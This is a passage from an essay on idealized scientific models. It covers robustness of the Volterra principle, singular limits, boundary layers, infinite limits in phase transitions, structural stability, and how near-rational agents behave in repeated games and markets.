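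From any other starting point with both species present, the two populations cycle forever. Plentiful prey feed a growing number of predators, which eat the prey down and then starve, and the prey recover. The equilibrium is still informative because it equals the average populations over each cycle. The growth of the prey per head is $r - aP$, which must average zero over a full cycle because the prey population ends where it began, so the average of $P$ is $r/a$. The same argument applied to the predators gives the average number of prey.

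A poison that kills both species at a rate of 0.2 lowers the prey's growth rate from 1 to 0.8 and raises the predators' death rate from 0.5 to 0.7. The new equilibrium has 0.8/0.1 = 8 predators and 0.7/0.05 = 14 prey. The number of prey rises because their average number depends on the predators' death rate and not on the prey's own growth rate. This result is called the Volterra principle. Fishing also kills both species, so less fishing should favor the predators, which is consistent with the wartime figures.

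The model lets prey multiply without limit when there are no predators, which is plainly false. Suppose instead that crowding slows them down, so that the environment can support at most $K = 100$:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV\left(1 - \frac{V}{K}\right) - aVP.$$

The predators' equation has not changed, so the equilibrium still has 10 prey, or 14 with poison. There are now 10 × 0.9 = 9 predators without poison and (0.86 − 0.2)/0.1 = 6.6 with it.

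| Model | Without poison | With poison | Cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crowding | 10 prey, 10 predators | 14 prey, 8 predators | Never die out |
| Crowding, capacity 100 | 10 prey, 9 predators | 14 prey, 6.6 predators | Die out |

The Volterra principle still holds when crowding is added, but the cycles no longer continue forever. Without poison, small swings around the equilibrium shrink in proportion to $e^{-rVt/2K}$, where $V$ is the equilibrium number of prey. At a capacity of 100, they halve in about 14 units of time, or one and a half cycles. At a capacity of 10,000, where crowding is barely noticeable, halving takes about 1,400 units, or more than 150 cycles. The swings last forever only if there is no crowding at all.

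Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, uses this case to set out the method in four steps. The scientist

1. looks for a result that the models share,
2. looks for the structure in them that produces it,
3. says what that structure corresponds to in the world, and
4. checks how much disturbance the link between structure and result can take.

The result is a conditional statement. Other things being equal, if the growth of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey, then a general poison will help the prey and hurt the predators. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) also simulated individual animals instead of smoothly varying populations, and found that the principle held there too.

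Räz (2017), in *The Volterra Principle Generalized*, then proved the principle for a broad class of equations that includes the ones Weisberg had studied. It holds for the equilibrium whenever predators catch more when there are more prey and the prey's growth per head does not rise with their numbers. The proof also shows that Weisberg's models were never really independent, because they give the same result as special cases of one general model. Räz also shows that the principle needs more than the conditions Weisberg and Reisman had stated, which were that more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. If the prey's growth per head rose from 1 when there are 10 prey to 1.4 when there are 14, the poisoned equilibrium would have (1.4 − 0.2)/0.1 = 12 predators, so the poison would have increased both species. That equilibrium is unstable, however, and populations near it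 would move away. Räz makes a related objection to one of Weisberg's models, in which predators can eat their fill. Its populations can keep cycling, and Weisberg gives no argument that they average out at the equilibrium whose shift he calculates.

### What agreement between false models is worth

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober argued in 1993 that agreement of this kind is not evidence. If a scientist knows that at least one of the models is true, then whatever they all imply is true. But if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement gives no reason to believe the result, and those are the cases where robustness analysis is supposed to help. Because it examines models, not data, Orzack and Sober also saw it as an attempt to confirm a claim about the world without observing it.

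Levins answered that scientists use observation twice, when they choose the core assumptions and again when they test the predictions. He described the search for robust results as a way to find out "how much we can get away with not knowing". Weisberg similarly concedes that robustness analysis confirms nothing by itself. It identifies a conditional statement, and confidence in that statement comes from the fact that equations of this sort have long described populations successfully. To apply the principle to a particular sea, scientists still have to show that the fish there have the shared structure and that nothing else interferes.

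Sober and Orzack renewed their criticism in 2025 with Brian McLoone. They argue that whether a result follows from certain assumptions is a matter of mathematics, and a perfectly logical reasoner is already certain of all mathematical truths. Deriving the Volterra principle from a second model therefore cannot change such a reasoner's probabilities. Lehtinen replies in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* that real scientists do not know in advance which assumptions a result depends on. When they derive the Volterra principle from a model in which prey can hide, they learn that it never depended on the assumption that prey cannot hide, and they can reasonably become more confident that it comes from the core.

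The 2025 argument assumes the ideal agent, with unlimited computation. A robustness analysis has no value for that agent, but it has some for a person. So the dispute is itself a case where relaxing an idealization about reasoning changes the answer, and Lehtinen's version looks like the better description of what scientists do.

The gain is modest, though, because it concerns the link between the core and the result. It becomes evidence about the world only if data support the core or another result that depends on the same core. Lehtinen allows that the confirmation "may never be very strong", and *Derivational Robustness and Independence* adds that high confidence in a result would require showing that it does not depend on any of the false assumptions. For example, a theorist might derive a conclusion about agents for many environments and utility functions, but always for a perfect optimizer.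 This would be a real achievement, but it would not test the assumption of perfect optimization.

### Assumptions that come as a package

Adding crowding to the predator–prey model was easy because crowding is a separate term. Rice argues that many idealizations are not separable in this way, and *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* works through an example from biology. Eiders are sea ducks that dive for mussels in the Arctic. They dive most when the current is strong, even though diving then gains them the least energy. Biologists explained this by calculating the diving schedule that yields the most energy over a whole tide, given how long mussels take to digest, and found that it matched what the ducks do.

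To get from "this schedule is best" to "evolution will produce it", such models typically assume an infinite population, offspring exactly like their parents, generations that never overlap and selection that never changes direction. Together these assumptions replace the real history of the ducks with a process that could not occur in any real population. They also make the mathematics possible. In an infinite population chance averages out, which is what allows the modeler to calculate where selection leads. One cannot take that assumption away and keep the rest of the calculation. (Rice also uses an example from physics that assumes infinitely many particles, which belongs to a separate debate over infinite limits.)

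The ideal agent has the same problem, because some of its assumptions depend on others and can't be dropped separately. An agent with limited computation does not know all the consequences of its beliefs, so its probabilities need not be consistent, and the act with the highest expected utility may not be well defined. It is then unclear what "optimizes almost perfectly" would mean. Knuuttila and Morgan discuss an older example. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight gave his model of economic man perfect knowledge and perfect foresight. He later remarked that this made the man a slot machine, with no intelligence and no need to reason. Correcting the model would mean adding the intelligence, which is much more work than adding a term for uncertainty.

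Even when two assumptions can be tested separately, testing each while holding the other at its ideal value can miss errors that appear only when both are false. For the walker discussed earlier, taking the umbrella beats leaving it by 1 when the probability of rain is 0.6. If the walker chooses carelessly only between options within 0.75 of each other, an observer can still predict that the walker takes the umbrella. The prediction is also safe if the walker optimizes perfectly but puts the probability of rain at 0.55, which cuts the umbrella's lead to 0.5. But if the walker has both flaws, the lead of 0.5 falls within the 0.75 margin, and the prediction is no longer safe.

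Rice's objection still allows a model to be checked as a whole. Weisberg and Reisman's simulations replaced the predator–prey equations with individual animals and chance events, rather than relaxing the equations' assumptions one at a time, and the Volterra principle still held. The equivalent for agents is to build a decision-maker limited from the start in computation, knowledge and consistency all at once, and see whether the theorem about the ideal agent holds for it. If even that is too hard, researchers can still measure a model's error without knowing which assumption causes it.

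## Singular limits and structural instability

The equations of a model often reveal whether a small correction will change its answer slightly or completely, before anyone works out the correction. A simple example is

$$\varepsilon x^2 + x - 1 = 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that stands for some neglected effect. Setting it to zero leaves $x - 1 = 0$, whose only solution is 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$ the solutions are about 0.990 and −101. The simplified equation gives a good estimate of one and no hint of the other. Shrinking $\varepsilon$ does not help, because at 0.0001 the second solution is about −10,001.

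A modeler can find the solution near 1 by starting from the idealized answer and adding corrections, $x = 1 - \varepsilon + 2\varepsilon^2 - \dots$. The first two corrections already give 0.9902. Mathematicians call this regular perturbation. Finding the other solution requires singular perturbation, because no series of small corrections to 1 leads to it. The neglected term, $\varepsilon x^2$, is small only while $x$ is not too large. At $x = -101$ it is about 102, as large in magnitude as the other two terms together.

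A change of units recovers the missing solution. Writing $x = y/\varepsilon$ turns the equation into $y^2 + y - \varepsilon = 0$, and setting $\varepsilon$ to zero now leaves two solutions, $y = 0$ and $y = -1$. The second corresponds to $x = -100$, which is nearly right. Rescaling can therefore turn a singular problem into a regular one, but only someone who suspects that a solution exists at a different scale will know to try it.

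Long times can cause the same trouble as large values of $x$. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, discusses Galileo's pendulum, for which part of the air resistance grows with the square of the speed. Suppose this part acts alone and reduces the width of the first swing by 1 percent. After $n$ swings the width is about $1/(1 + 0.01n)$ of what it was, while a simple correction to the frictionless pendulum gives $1 - 0.01n$. After ten swings these are 0.91 and 0.90, but after 200 they are one third and −1, which is impossible for a width. Physicists avoid this by assuming from the start that the width changes slowly. Wayne objects that this assumption comes from watching pendulums, not from the equation of motion, so it is not the principled correction that a Galilean idealization requires. That seems too strict, since anyone can check the result by solving the equation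 numerically.

### When the infinite system is the wrong one

Norton distinguishes two meanings of "taking the limit." One can follow a property through a series of systems and see what value it approaches, or imagine a system at the end of the series and ask what properties it has. The imagined system's properties may differ from the values approached in the series.

Inserting a cylinder of length $a$ between the halves of a ball of radius 1 makes a capsule with surface area $2\pi a + 4\pi$ and volume $\pi a + 4\pi/3$. The ratio of surface area to volume approaches 2 as $a$ grows. An infinitely long cylinder of radius 1 also has a ratio of 2, so it is a good substitute for a very long capsule.

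Stretching the ball into an ellipsoid instead, so that it reaches a distance $a$ from its center in each direction, gives a volume of $4\pi a/3$ and a surface area that approaches $\pi^2 a$ as $a$ grows. The ratio of surface area to volume therefore approaches $3\pi/4$, or about 2.36. The ellipsoid also seems to turn into an infinite cylinder, but the cylinder's ratio is still 2, about 15 percent too low. The ratios differ because an ellipsoid tapers. Halfway from the center to the tip, its radius is 0.87, however long it is. As the ellipsoid lengthens, its surface near any fixed point flattens into a cylinder, but the tapering part always makes up the same share of the whole. An infinite cylinder is therefore a good model of the middle of a long ellipsoid but not of its total surface.

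Sometimes a series of finite systems has no infinite system as its limit. As a sphere grows, its surface-to-volume ratio, $3/r$, approaches zero, but an infinite sphere would consist of points infinitely far from its center, and no such points exist. Norton advises relying on the value that the finite systems approach and modifying or dropping the infinite system when it has a different value.

### Drag in a fluid without viscosity

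In 1752 the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert proved that a body moving at constant speed through an ideal fluid without viscosity, or internal friction, meets no drag. The simplest case to follow is a long cylinder lying across the flow. In a fluid of density $\rho$ moving past at speed $U$, the pressure on its surface differs from the pressure far away by

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\rho U^2\,(1 - 4\sin^2\theta),$$

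where $\theta$ is the angle measured from the front. The formula gives the same value at $\theta$ and at $180° - \theta$, so the push on the back exactly cancels the push on the front. Air and water have very little viscosity, which suggests that drag in them should be close to zero, but it is substantial.

Viscosity enters the equations of motion through second derivatives of the velocity. Without it only first derivatives remain, so solutions can satisfy fewer conditions at a boundary. They can still satisfy the condition that no fluid passes through the body's surface, but not the condition that the fluid touching the surface sticks to it, as real fluid does. Neglecting viscosity is therefore like dropping $\varepsilon x^2$, because in both cases the small coefficient multiplies the term that determines what kind of equation it is.

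The German engineer Ludwig Prandtl worked out what happens near the surface in a paper he presented at a mathematical congress in Heidelberg in 1904. *Fifty Years of Boundary-Layer Theory and Experiment* describes the paper as an attempt to explain d'Alembert's paradox and notes that other researchers were slow to accept it. According to Anderson (2005), in *Ludwig Prandtl's Boundary Layer*, Prandtl's idea was that friction has effects only very near the surface of a moving object. In this thin boundary layer, the fluid's speed relative to the object rises from zero to almost its full value.

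A rough calculation gives the thickness of this layer. In a time $t$, viscosity spreads the slowing effect of the surface over a distance of about $\sqrt{\nu t}$, where $\nu$ is the viscosity divided by the density. The fluid takes a time $L/U$ to pass a plate of length $L$, so the thickness is proportional to

$$\delta = \sqrt{\nu L/U}.$$

For air flowing past half a meter of plate at 10 m/s, $\delta$ is about 0.9 millimeters, and the whole layer is about five times as thick. If the viscosity were a hundred times lower, the layer would be ten times thinner and the speed would change ten times as steeply across it, so the friction on the plate would fall only tenfold. Measuring distances from the surface in units of $\delta$ serves the same purpose as measuring $x$ in units of $1/\varepsilon$.

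The drag on a thin plate approaches zero as viscosity does, though slowly. Blunt bodies behave differently because the flow separates from them. Past the widest part of a sphere, the pressure rises toward the back, and the slow fluid in the boundary layer lacks the momentum to keep moving against it. The layer leaves the surface and forms a wake of eddies at low pressure, so the push on the back no longer cancels the push on the front. Prandtl already dealt with these eddies in *Motion of Fluids with Very Little Viscosity* (1904). The drag coefficient of a smooth sphere, which scales the drag by density, speed and area, stays at roughly 0.4 to 0.5 over a hundredfold drop in viscosity, with no sign in that range of approaching d'Alembert's zero.

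Outside the boundary layer and the wake, the equations without viscosity are very accurate, and engineers use them to calculate the lift on slender wings. Prandtl's theory shows where the idealization fails, which is much more useful than knowing only that it is false.

### Whether boiling requires infinitely many molecules

Some physicists and philosophers have argued that an infinite idealization can be impossible to do without. When water boils, its density jumps. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behavior of matter from its molecules, gets such quantities from the partition function, a sum with one term for each state the molecules can be in:

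$$Z = \sum_i e^{-E_i/kT}.$$

Here $E_i$ is the energy of a state, $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant. For a finite number of molecules, $Z$ is a smooth function of temperature, and so are the quantities that physicists derive from it. A true jump in any of them requires infinitely many molecules. If a phase transition has to be a true jump, then water boiling in a kettle does not undergo one, because the number of molecules is finite.

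Batterman concluded that the infinite limit is indispensable to the explanation. In Wayne's account, these idealizations do not approximate the real system, and physicists treat them as essential even though they cannot remove them gradually. The idealizations explain why many quantities near a critical temperature vary as a power of the distance from it, and why very different substances share the same few exponents.

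Norton replies that physicists use the limit of the properties and do not need an infinite system. He illustrates this with the function $(x/L)^{2n}$, which is smooth for every finite $n$. At $n = 1$ it is a shallow bowl. At $n = 1{,}000$ it is about two billionths when $x$ is 1 percent below $L$ and over 400 million when $x$ is 1 percent above. The limit is a vertical wall, and no instrument could distinguish it from the smooth curve at $n = 10^{23}$, which is still finite. The philosopher Jeremy Butterfield calls this "emergence before the limit".

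Norton makes the same point about the renormalization group, the method that explains the shared powers. The method repeatedly replaces clusters of molecules with single units and requires each new description to have the same partition function as the old one. With infinitely many molecules, the partition function would be zero or infinite and this requirement would constrain nothing, so the calculation must be about finite systems, however large.

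An actual infinite system can also behave in ways that no finite one does. One example is a row of equal masses joined by springs, all initially at rest. Each mass accelerates according to the positions of its two neighbors, so if we choose a motion for two adjacent masses, we can calculate how the next one must move to produce it, then the one after that, and so on. This fails in a finite row because the last mass has no further neighbor to drive it. Norton shows that an infinite row, which has no last mass, can start moving without a cause and violate the conservation of energy, but lengthening a finite row brings it no closer to doing this.

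Earman's principle is that a genuine effect must survive the removal of the idealization. Boiling passes this test, but only if "jump" means a change too steep to measure rather than a mathematical discontinuity. Norton adds that finding a real discontinuity would refute the atomic theory of matter. The physicist Michael Fisher noted that in experiments on deliberately small samples, the transition rounds off. Luo and Chua think that Norton, Butterfield, and Tarun Menon and Craig Callender, among others, have largely answered Batterman. That seems right on the question of whether anything infinite has to exist, but the limit is still useful as the simplest description of what very large systems have in common.

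### Small errors in the equations

Unlike in the cases so far, a modeler usually does not know exactly what the equations leave out, and would like some assurance that no small omission matters. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem demanded that a reliable model's conclusions stay about the same when its assumptions are only approximately true, which *Sensitivity Analysis* calls his "principle of stability".

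Structural stability is a mathematical version of this demand. A model is structurally stable if its qualitative behavior survives every sufficiently small change in its equations. For a model that applies a rule $f$ at each step, Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, gives the standard definition: every rule $g$ close enough to $f$ must satisfy

$$f = h^{-1} \circ g \circ h$$

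for some continuous relabeling $h$ of the states that one can also continuously undo. ("Close" here covers the slopes of the rules as well as their values.) Under a rule that halves a number at every step, all numbers shrink toward zero, and multiplying by 0.51 instead makes no qualitative difference. A rule that leaves every number unchanged is unstable, because multiplying by 0.999 makes them all shrink and multiplying by 1.001 makes them grow. The endless predator–prey cycles are unstable in the same way.

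Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014), in *Laplace’s Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, used this idea to argue that nearly correct equations can produce worthless forecasts. They imagined a pond whose fish population, as a fraction $r$ of the most it can hold, changes every week. The forecaster's model is $r \to 4r(1-r)$. The true rule mixes in a little of another curve:

$$r \to 0.9 \times 4r(1-r) + 0.1 \times \tfrac{16}{5}\,r(1 - 2r^2 + r^3).$$

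The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in one step. Both are chaotic, so small errors in the starting population grow quickly, and it makes sense to forecast probabilities instead of a single number. Frigg and colleagues represented the uncertainty with 1,024 starting points and ran them all under both rules. The forecasts overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks but barely overlapped after eight. When they repeated the test 2,048 times with different starting points, the model's probabilities at eight weeks were in line with the true ones only about a quarter of the time.

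They also had the forecaster open a casino that set its odds by the four-week forecast, which looks quite good. The gamblers knew no more than the house and followed a simple rule: each bet a tenth of their money on outcomes in one band of probability. Most casinos that started with a million pounds went bankrupt within a few rounds, and none lasted beyond 40. In a trial with one set of starting points, the house stopped losing money when it refused to treat any outcome as less than 20 percent likely, but its odds then no longer corresponded to probabilities that add up to one.

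Frigg and colleagues call this sensitivity to model error the hawkmoth effect, by analogy with the butterfly effect, and argue that it is probably widespread. They cite the mathematician Stephen Smale's result that some higher-dimensional systems have no structurally stable system close to them, whereas almost all smooth flows on two-dimensional surfaces are structurally stable. They therefore want anyone who forecasts with a nonlinear model to show that it is structurally stable, though they admit they have no rigorous proof linking instability to bad probabilities.

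In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths* (2017), Nabergall, Navas and the philosopher Eric Winsberg dispute this. They accept that small changes in a model sometimes ruin its forecasts but question how common this is. A single badly behaved nearby model, however untypical, is enough to make a model structurally unstable, and the definition sets no condition on how large the resulting errors are or how fast they grow. They also doubt that the largest difference between two models after one step is a good measure of how close the models are.

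Simple cases support them on what the definition of structural stability can establish. The rule that leaves numbers unchanged is structurally unstable, but if the true rule multiplies them by 0.9999, the forecast is off by less than a tenth of a percent after eight steps. By contrast, a rule that doubles a pointer's position at each step on a dial of circumference 1, wrapping around as needed, is structurally stable. If the true rule also adds 0.001 each time, renumbering the dial turns one rule exactly into the other. Yet from the same starting position, the two pointers are 0.255 apart after eight steps, about a quarter of the way around, and the two rules send a narrow enough cloud of starting points to separate places. The forecast fails because of how fast errors grow. The fish model also doubles small errors at each step on average, so an error of 0.005 grows to the size of the whole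 range in seven or eight steps.

This weakens the argument that the warning applies to nonlinear models generally, though the warning still holds for chaotic models. Lam observes that both sides agree model error can be a real worry and disagree mainly about its scope. He adds that a qualitative difference, such as settling into a different long-run pattern, can matter for a decision even if nobody can quantify it. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail.

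### Warning signs

Few modelers can prove that a limit is well behaved, but some features of a model are good reasons to check. None of these features is conclusive, and how much each one matters depends on the question being asked. The quadratic equation, for example, still has a good solution near 1.

- A neglected term changes the kind of equation. Typical cases are a small number multiplying the highest power or the highest derivative. It helps to count the solutions, or the boundary conditions that the equations can satisfy, before and after dropping the term. A different count means that the simplified model has lost something.
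- The order of two limits matters. Suppose $N$ atoms in a magnet always point the same way, so that in a weak field $h$, in suitable units, their average alignment is $\tanh(Nh)$. Letting the field vanish first gives 0, but letting $N$ grow without limit first gives 1, however weak the field. A real magnet has a finite $N$ and a field that is not quite zero, so the number to look at is the product $Nh$. With $10^{20}$ atoms and a field of $10^{-10}$ it is ten billion, and the atoms are aligned.
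- The conclusion is about infinite time. "Forever" and "eventually" should prompt the question of how long. The pendulum that loses 1 percent on its first swing takes about 100 swings to lose half its width, so the frictionless model is fine for five swings and useless for 500. Long-run claims are not always the fragile ones, however. In the fish pond, the two sets of forecasts that had separated by week 8 looked alike again by week 32, because both had spread out into similar long-run distributions.
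- The result depends on an exact tie. The walker with the umbrella is indifferent only if the chance of rain is exactly 0.5. Real quantities are almost never exactly equal, so a modeler should move the assumption slightly in both directions and see what happens on each side.

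## Small departures from rationality in games and markets

The walker who misjudged the chance of rain by two percentage points lost only 0.1 in expected value. Small mistakes often do this little harm when an agent decides alone, because the environment, like the weather in this case, does not respond to them. When agents' results depend on one another's choices, a small mistake by one agent, or even the suspicion of one, can change what is best for the others. Game theorists usually predict behavior in such situations by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own. In several well-known games and markets, the equilibrium for perfectly rational agents differs greatly from what almost perfectly rational agents would do.

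### One hundred rounds of the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does. (The players choose independently, unlike in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where they are copies of each other.)

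Suppose two players play exactly 100 rounds and both know it. Backward induction solves the game from the last round. In round 100 there is no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. In round 99 both foresee this and cannot change it, so they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Perfectly rational players therefore earn 100 points each when they could have had 300, and adding more rounds does not help. Only a game with no last round has equilibria with lasting cooperation.

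Now suppose each player cooperates until the other defects and then defects for the rest of the game. Each earns 300 points. A player who deviates can gain at most 2 points, by defecting only in round 100. Defecting from round 99 on earns 5 + 1 points, the same as cooperating in both rounds, and starting any earlier loses points. A gain of 2 points over 100 rounds averages 0.02 per round, so players who are content to come within 0.02 of the best possible average can cooperate to the end. Game theorists call this an approximate equilibrium, or ε-equilibrium, because no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy.

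In *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), Roy Radner modeled firms that repeatedly choose how much to produce and are satisfied to get close to their best response. He proved that if the industry lasts long enough compared with the number of firms, a cartel of any given duration is an approximate equilibrium.

The loss of 0.02 per round is small only because it averages a single large mistake over 100 rounds. A player who cooperates in round 100 gives up 2 of a possible 5 points, and could notice this when the round arrives. Suppose instead that the players keep reassessing the loss, averaging it over the rounds that remain, and tolerate up to 0.1 per round. They can then cooperate for 81 rounds, because a gain of 2 spread over the last 20 rounds is exactly 0.1 per round. They defect for the remaining 19. In a game of 1,000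 rounds they would cooperate for 981, so cooperation still fills most of a long game.

In *Is Behavioural Economics doomed?*, David Levine treats the tolerance ε as a measure of how far the players' true payoffs may differ from the ones the modeler wrote down. On that reading, a modeler who might be wrong about the payoffs by 0.02 per round cannot rule out cooperation, even if the players maximize perfectly.

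### A small doubt or a limited memory

*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) keeps both players as strict maximizers and changes only what one of them believes. One player, Col, assigns a small probability δ to the possibility that the other, Row, can play only tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Col's previous move. This gives a rational Row a reputation to protect. If Row ever defects when tit-for-tat would cooperate, Col learns that Row is rational, and by backward induction both defect from then on.

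With the payoffs above, their proof implies that a rational Row will certainly play tit-for-tat while more than 6/δ + 2 rounds remain. If δ is 0.1, that is 62 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds Row behaves like tit-for-tat for at least the first 938. The number of rounds in which anyone defects also has an upper limit that does not depend on the length of the game. Any doubt, however small, therefore leads to cooperation in almost all of a long enough game, whereas players with no doubt never cooperate. As with the atoms in the magnet, the result depends on a product, here the doubt times the number of rounds. The proof guarantees nothing until that product exceeds about 6, although Kreps and colleagues note that their limits are loose.

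Cooperation can arise even if Col knows that Row is rational, as long as Row is not sure that Col knows. Row will then imitate tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving Col, and Col will pretend to be deceived because Col also benefits from cooperation. Kreps and colleagues show that the argument extends to further layers of uncertainty about what the other player knows. Cooperation disappears only when Row's rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both players know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end.

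Some doubts have no such effect. If only one player is unsure of the other's single-round payoffs, defecting in every round is still the only equilibrium. If both are unsure, cooperation is possible but not guaranteed. Predicting how nearly rational players will behave therefore requires knowing how they depart from rationality, as well as by how much. Andreoni and Miller, in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested the reputation model in an experiment and found that it predicted behavior well.

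Abraham Neyman's *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1985) limits the players' memory instead. Each player chooses a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that changes state according to what the opponent does. In a 100-round game, cooperating until the other player defects takes two states, while cooperating for 99 rounds and then defecting takes 100, because the machine has to count the rounds. If neither player has more than 99 states, neither can make this profitable deviation, and conditional cooperation is an exact equilibrium.

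Cooperation also survives when the players have far more memory than they need to count the rounds. For any whole number $k$ and a long enough game of $T$ rounds, if both players have between $T^{1/k}$ and $T^k$ states, there is an equilibrium whose average payoff is within $1/k$ of full cooperation. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) explain that the players use up the spare memory by making random moves that each has to remember. They doubt that this is why people cooperate, which seems fair. According to Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, universal defection returns once the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The perfect player has an extravagant number of strategies to choose from. Neyman notes that for 100 rounds, writing down that number would take more digits than there are letters in all the world's books.

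In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian treat Neyman's theorem as a result about bounded optimality, which they propose as a replacement for perfect rationality in AI. A bounded-optimal agent runs the best program its hardware allows, though that program may not always choose the best action.

Halpern and Pass deduct points for using memory instead of capping it. If each round counts for 5 percent less than the one before, the 2 points gained by defecting in round 100 are worth only 0.012 at the start. Any larger deduction for keeping count makes tit-for-tat an equilibrium in their version of the game. They suggest testing this by showing players a counter of the rounds remaining. If the players then behave differently, remembering the round number probably took effort.

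The prediction for ideally rational agents may still come true eventually. Nachbar (1989), in *The evolution of cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma*, simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Partial cooperation could flourish for long periods before defectors exploited it and wiped it out.

### The electronic mail game

Backward induction also requires common knowledge of when the game ends. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, also by Neyman, shows that cooperation becomes possible without it, even if the players always know the number of rounds to within one and nearly always know it exactly. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein 1989) examines how much common knowledge matters in a single-round game where the players want to coordinate.

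In a simplified version of the game, two players, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Lizzi and Joanna, each choose between a safe action A, which always pays 0, and a risky action B. B pays 2 if conditions are good and the other player also chooses it, and otherwise loses 4. Conditions are good with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi can see whether they are. If they are, her computer sends a message to Joanna's, which automatically confirms it. Lizzi's computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange, so the computers send 100 messages on average. Each player sees how many messages her own computer has sent.

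If it were common knowledge that conditions are good, both players could choose B and get 2 each. Even 50 confirmations in each direction are not close enough to common knowledge for this to work.

1. If conditions are bad, Lizzi knows it and chooses A.
2. If Joanna receives nothing, she is 99 percent sure that conditions are bad, so she chooses A.
3. Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one message and received no reply. Either her message got lost (probability 0.01) or it arrived and the reply got lost (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The chance that her own message got lost is therefore 50.25 percent, and in that case Joanna chooses A. Choosing B would bring Lizzi at most 0.4975 × 2 − 0.5025 × 4, or about −1.0, so she chooses A.
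4. Suppose Joanna's computer has sent one reply and received nothing more. If her reply got lost, Lizzi is in the position just described and chooses A. The odds are the same, so Joanna chooses A too.

The same argument applies to any number of messages, so neither player ever chooses B. A more reliable network does not help, because even if it lost only one message in a million, each player would still think it slightly more likely than not that her own last message was the one lost. *Faulty Communication* shows that Rubinstein's conclusion also holds with more realistic timing and with more than two players. The conclusion does depend on players following the whole chain of reasoning. A pair who stopped after ten steps would have no such reason to avoid B after 100 messages.

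In the same year, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed a better way to measure closeness to common knowledge. Morris (1999) explains in *Approximate common knowledge revisited* that an event is common $p$-belief if both players give it a probability of at least $p$, both give a probability of at least $p$ to the event that they both do this, and so on. When $p$ is close to 1, behavior can be close to what it would be under common knowledge. In the simplified game, a player should choose B only if she is at least two-thirds sure that conditions are good and that the other player will also choose B. Exchanging messages never makes good conditions common $p$-belief for any $p$ of one half or more, because each player always doubts that her last message arrived.

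Replacing the exchange with one announcement, made only when conditions are good, achieves what 100 confirmations cannot, even if each player independently has only a 99 percent chance of hearing it. Anyone who hears it is 99 percent sure that the other player did too, so if both plan to choose B on hearing it, B's expected payoff is 0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 4 = 1.94. As the announcement becomes more reliable, the outcome approaches the one under common knowledge. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* makes a similar point with a mediator who informs both players symmetrically.

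The wording of the definition of common belief matters. Suppose it required only that Lizzi believes that Joanna believes that Lizzi believes, and so on, each with probability at least $p$, with no condition on what both believe together. Morris constructs cases where an event nearly always meets that requirement for a $p$ close to 1 but is never common belief at any level above one half. Monderer and Samet's measure restores continuity because it implies that the e-mail players were never close to common knowledge. That seems right, but nobody could have inferred it from the network's 99 percent reliability alone.

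### Small losses and larger effects

Markets can magnify small errors without a long chain of reasoning. In a textbook economy where everyone is fully rational, if everyone expects the amount of money to rise by 4 percent, firms raise their prices by 4 percent and produce the same as before. Akerlof and Yellen showed in 1985 that output can change significantly if some firms are slow to adjust their prices, even though the delay costs those firms very little.

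The cost is small because profit is flat at its peak. If $\pi(p)$ is a firm's profit at price $p$ and $p^*$ is its best price, an error of size $x$ changes profit to about

$$\pi(p^* + x) \approx \pi(p^*) + \pi'(p^*)\,x + \tfrac{1}{2}\pi''(p^*)\,x^2.$$

The slope $\pi'(p^*)$ is zero at the best price, which leaves only the term in $x^2$. No firm chose the level of total output, so it is not at such a peak and can change in proportion to $x$.

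For a worked example, suppose a firm's best price increase is a quarter of the rise in money plus three quarters of the average price increase, because firms do not want to stray far from their competitors. If money rises by 4 percent and a fifth of firms leave their prices alone, the other firms choose an increase of $p$ percent, where

$$p = \tfrac{1}{4}(4) + \tfrac{3}{4}(0.8p), \quad\text{so}\quad p = 2.5.$$

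The average price increase is 0.8 × 2.5 = 2 percent. Since money has risen by 4 percent, people can buy about 2 percent more, and output rises by that amount. If no firm had adjusted its price, output would have risen by 4 percent, so the fifth of firms that did not adjust produced half of the full effect.

The firms that did not change their prices now charge 2.5 percent less than the most profitable price. If a pricing error of $x$ reduces profit by a share $4x^2$, they lose 4 × 0.025², or 0.25 percent, of their profit. If money rises by 2 percent instead, the effect on output halves to 1 percent, but the loss falls to 0.0625 percent. This calculation does not show whether competition would eventually remove such firms.

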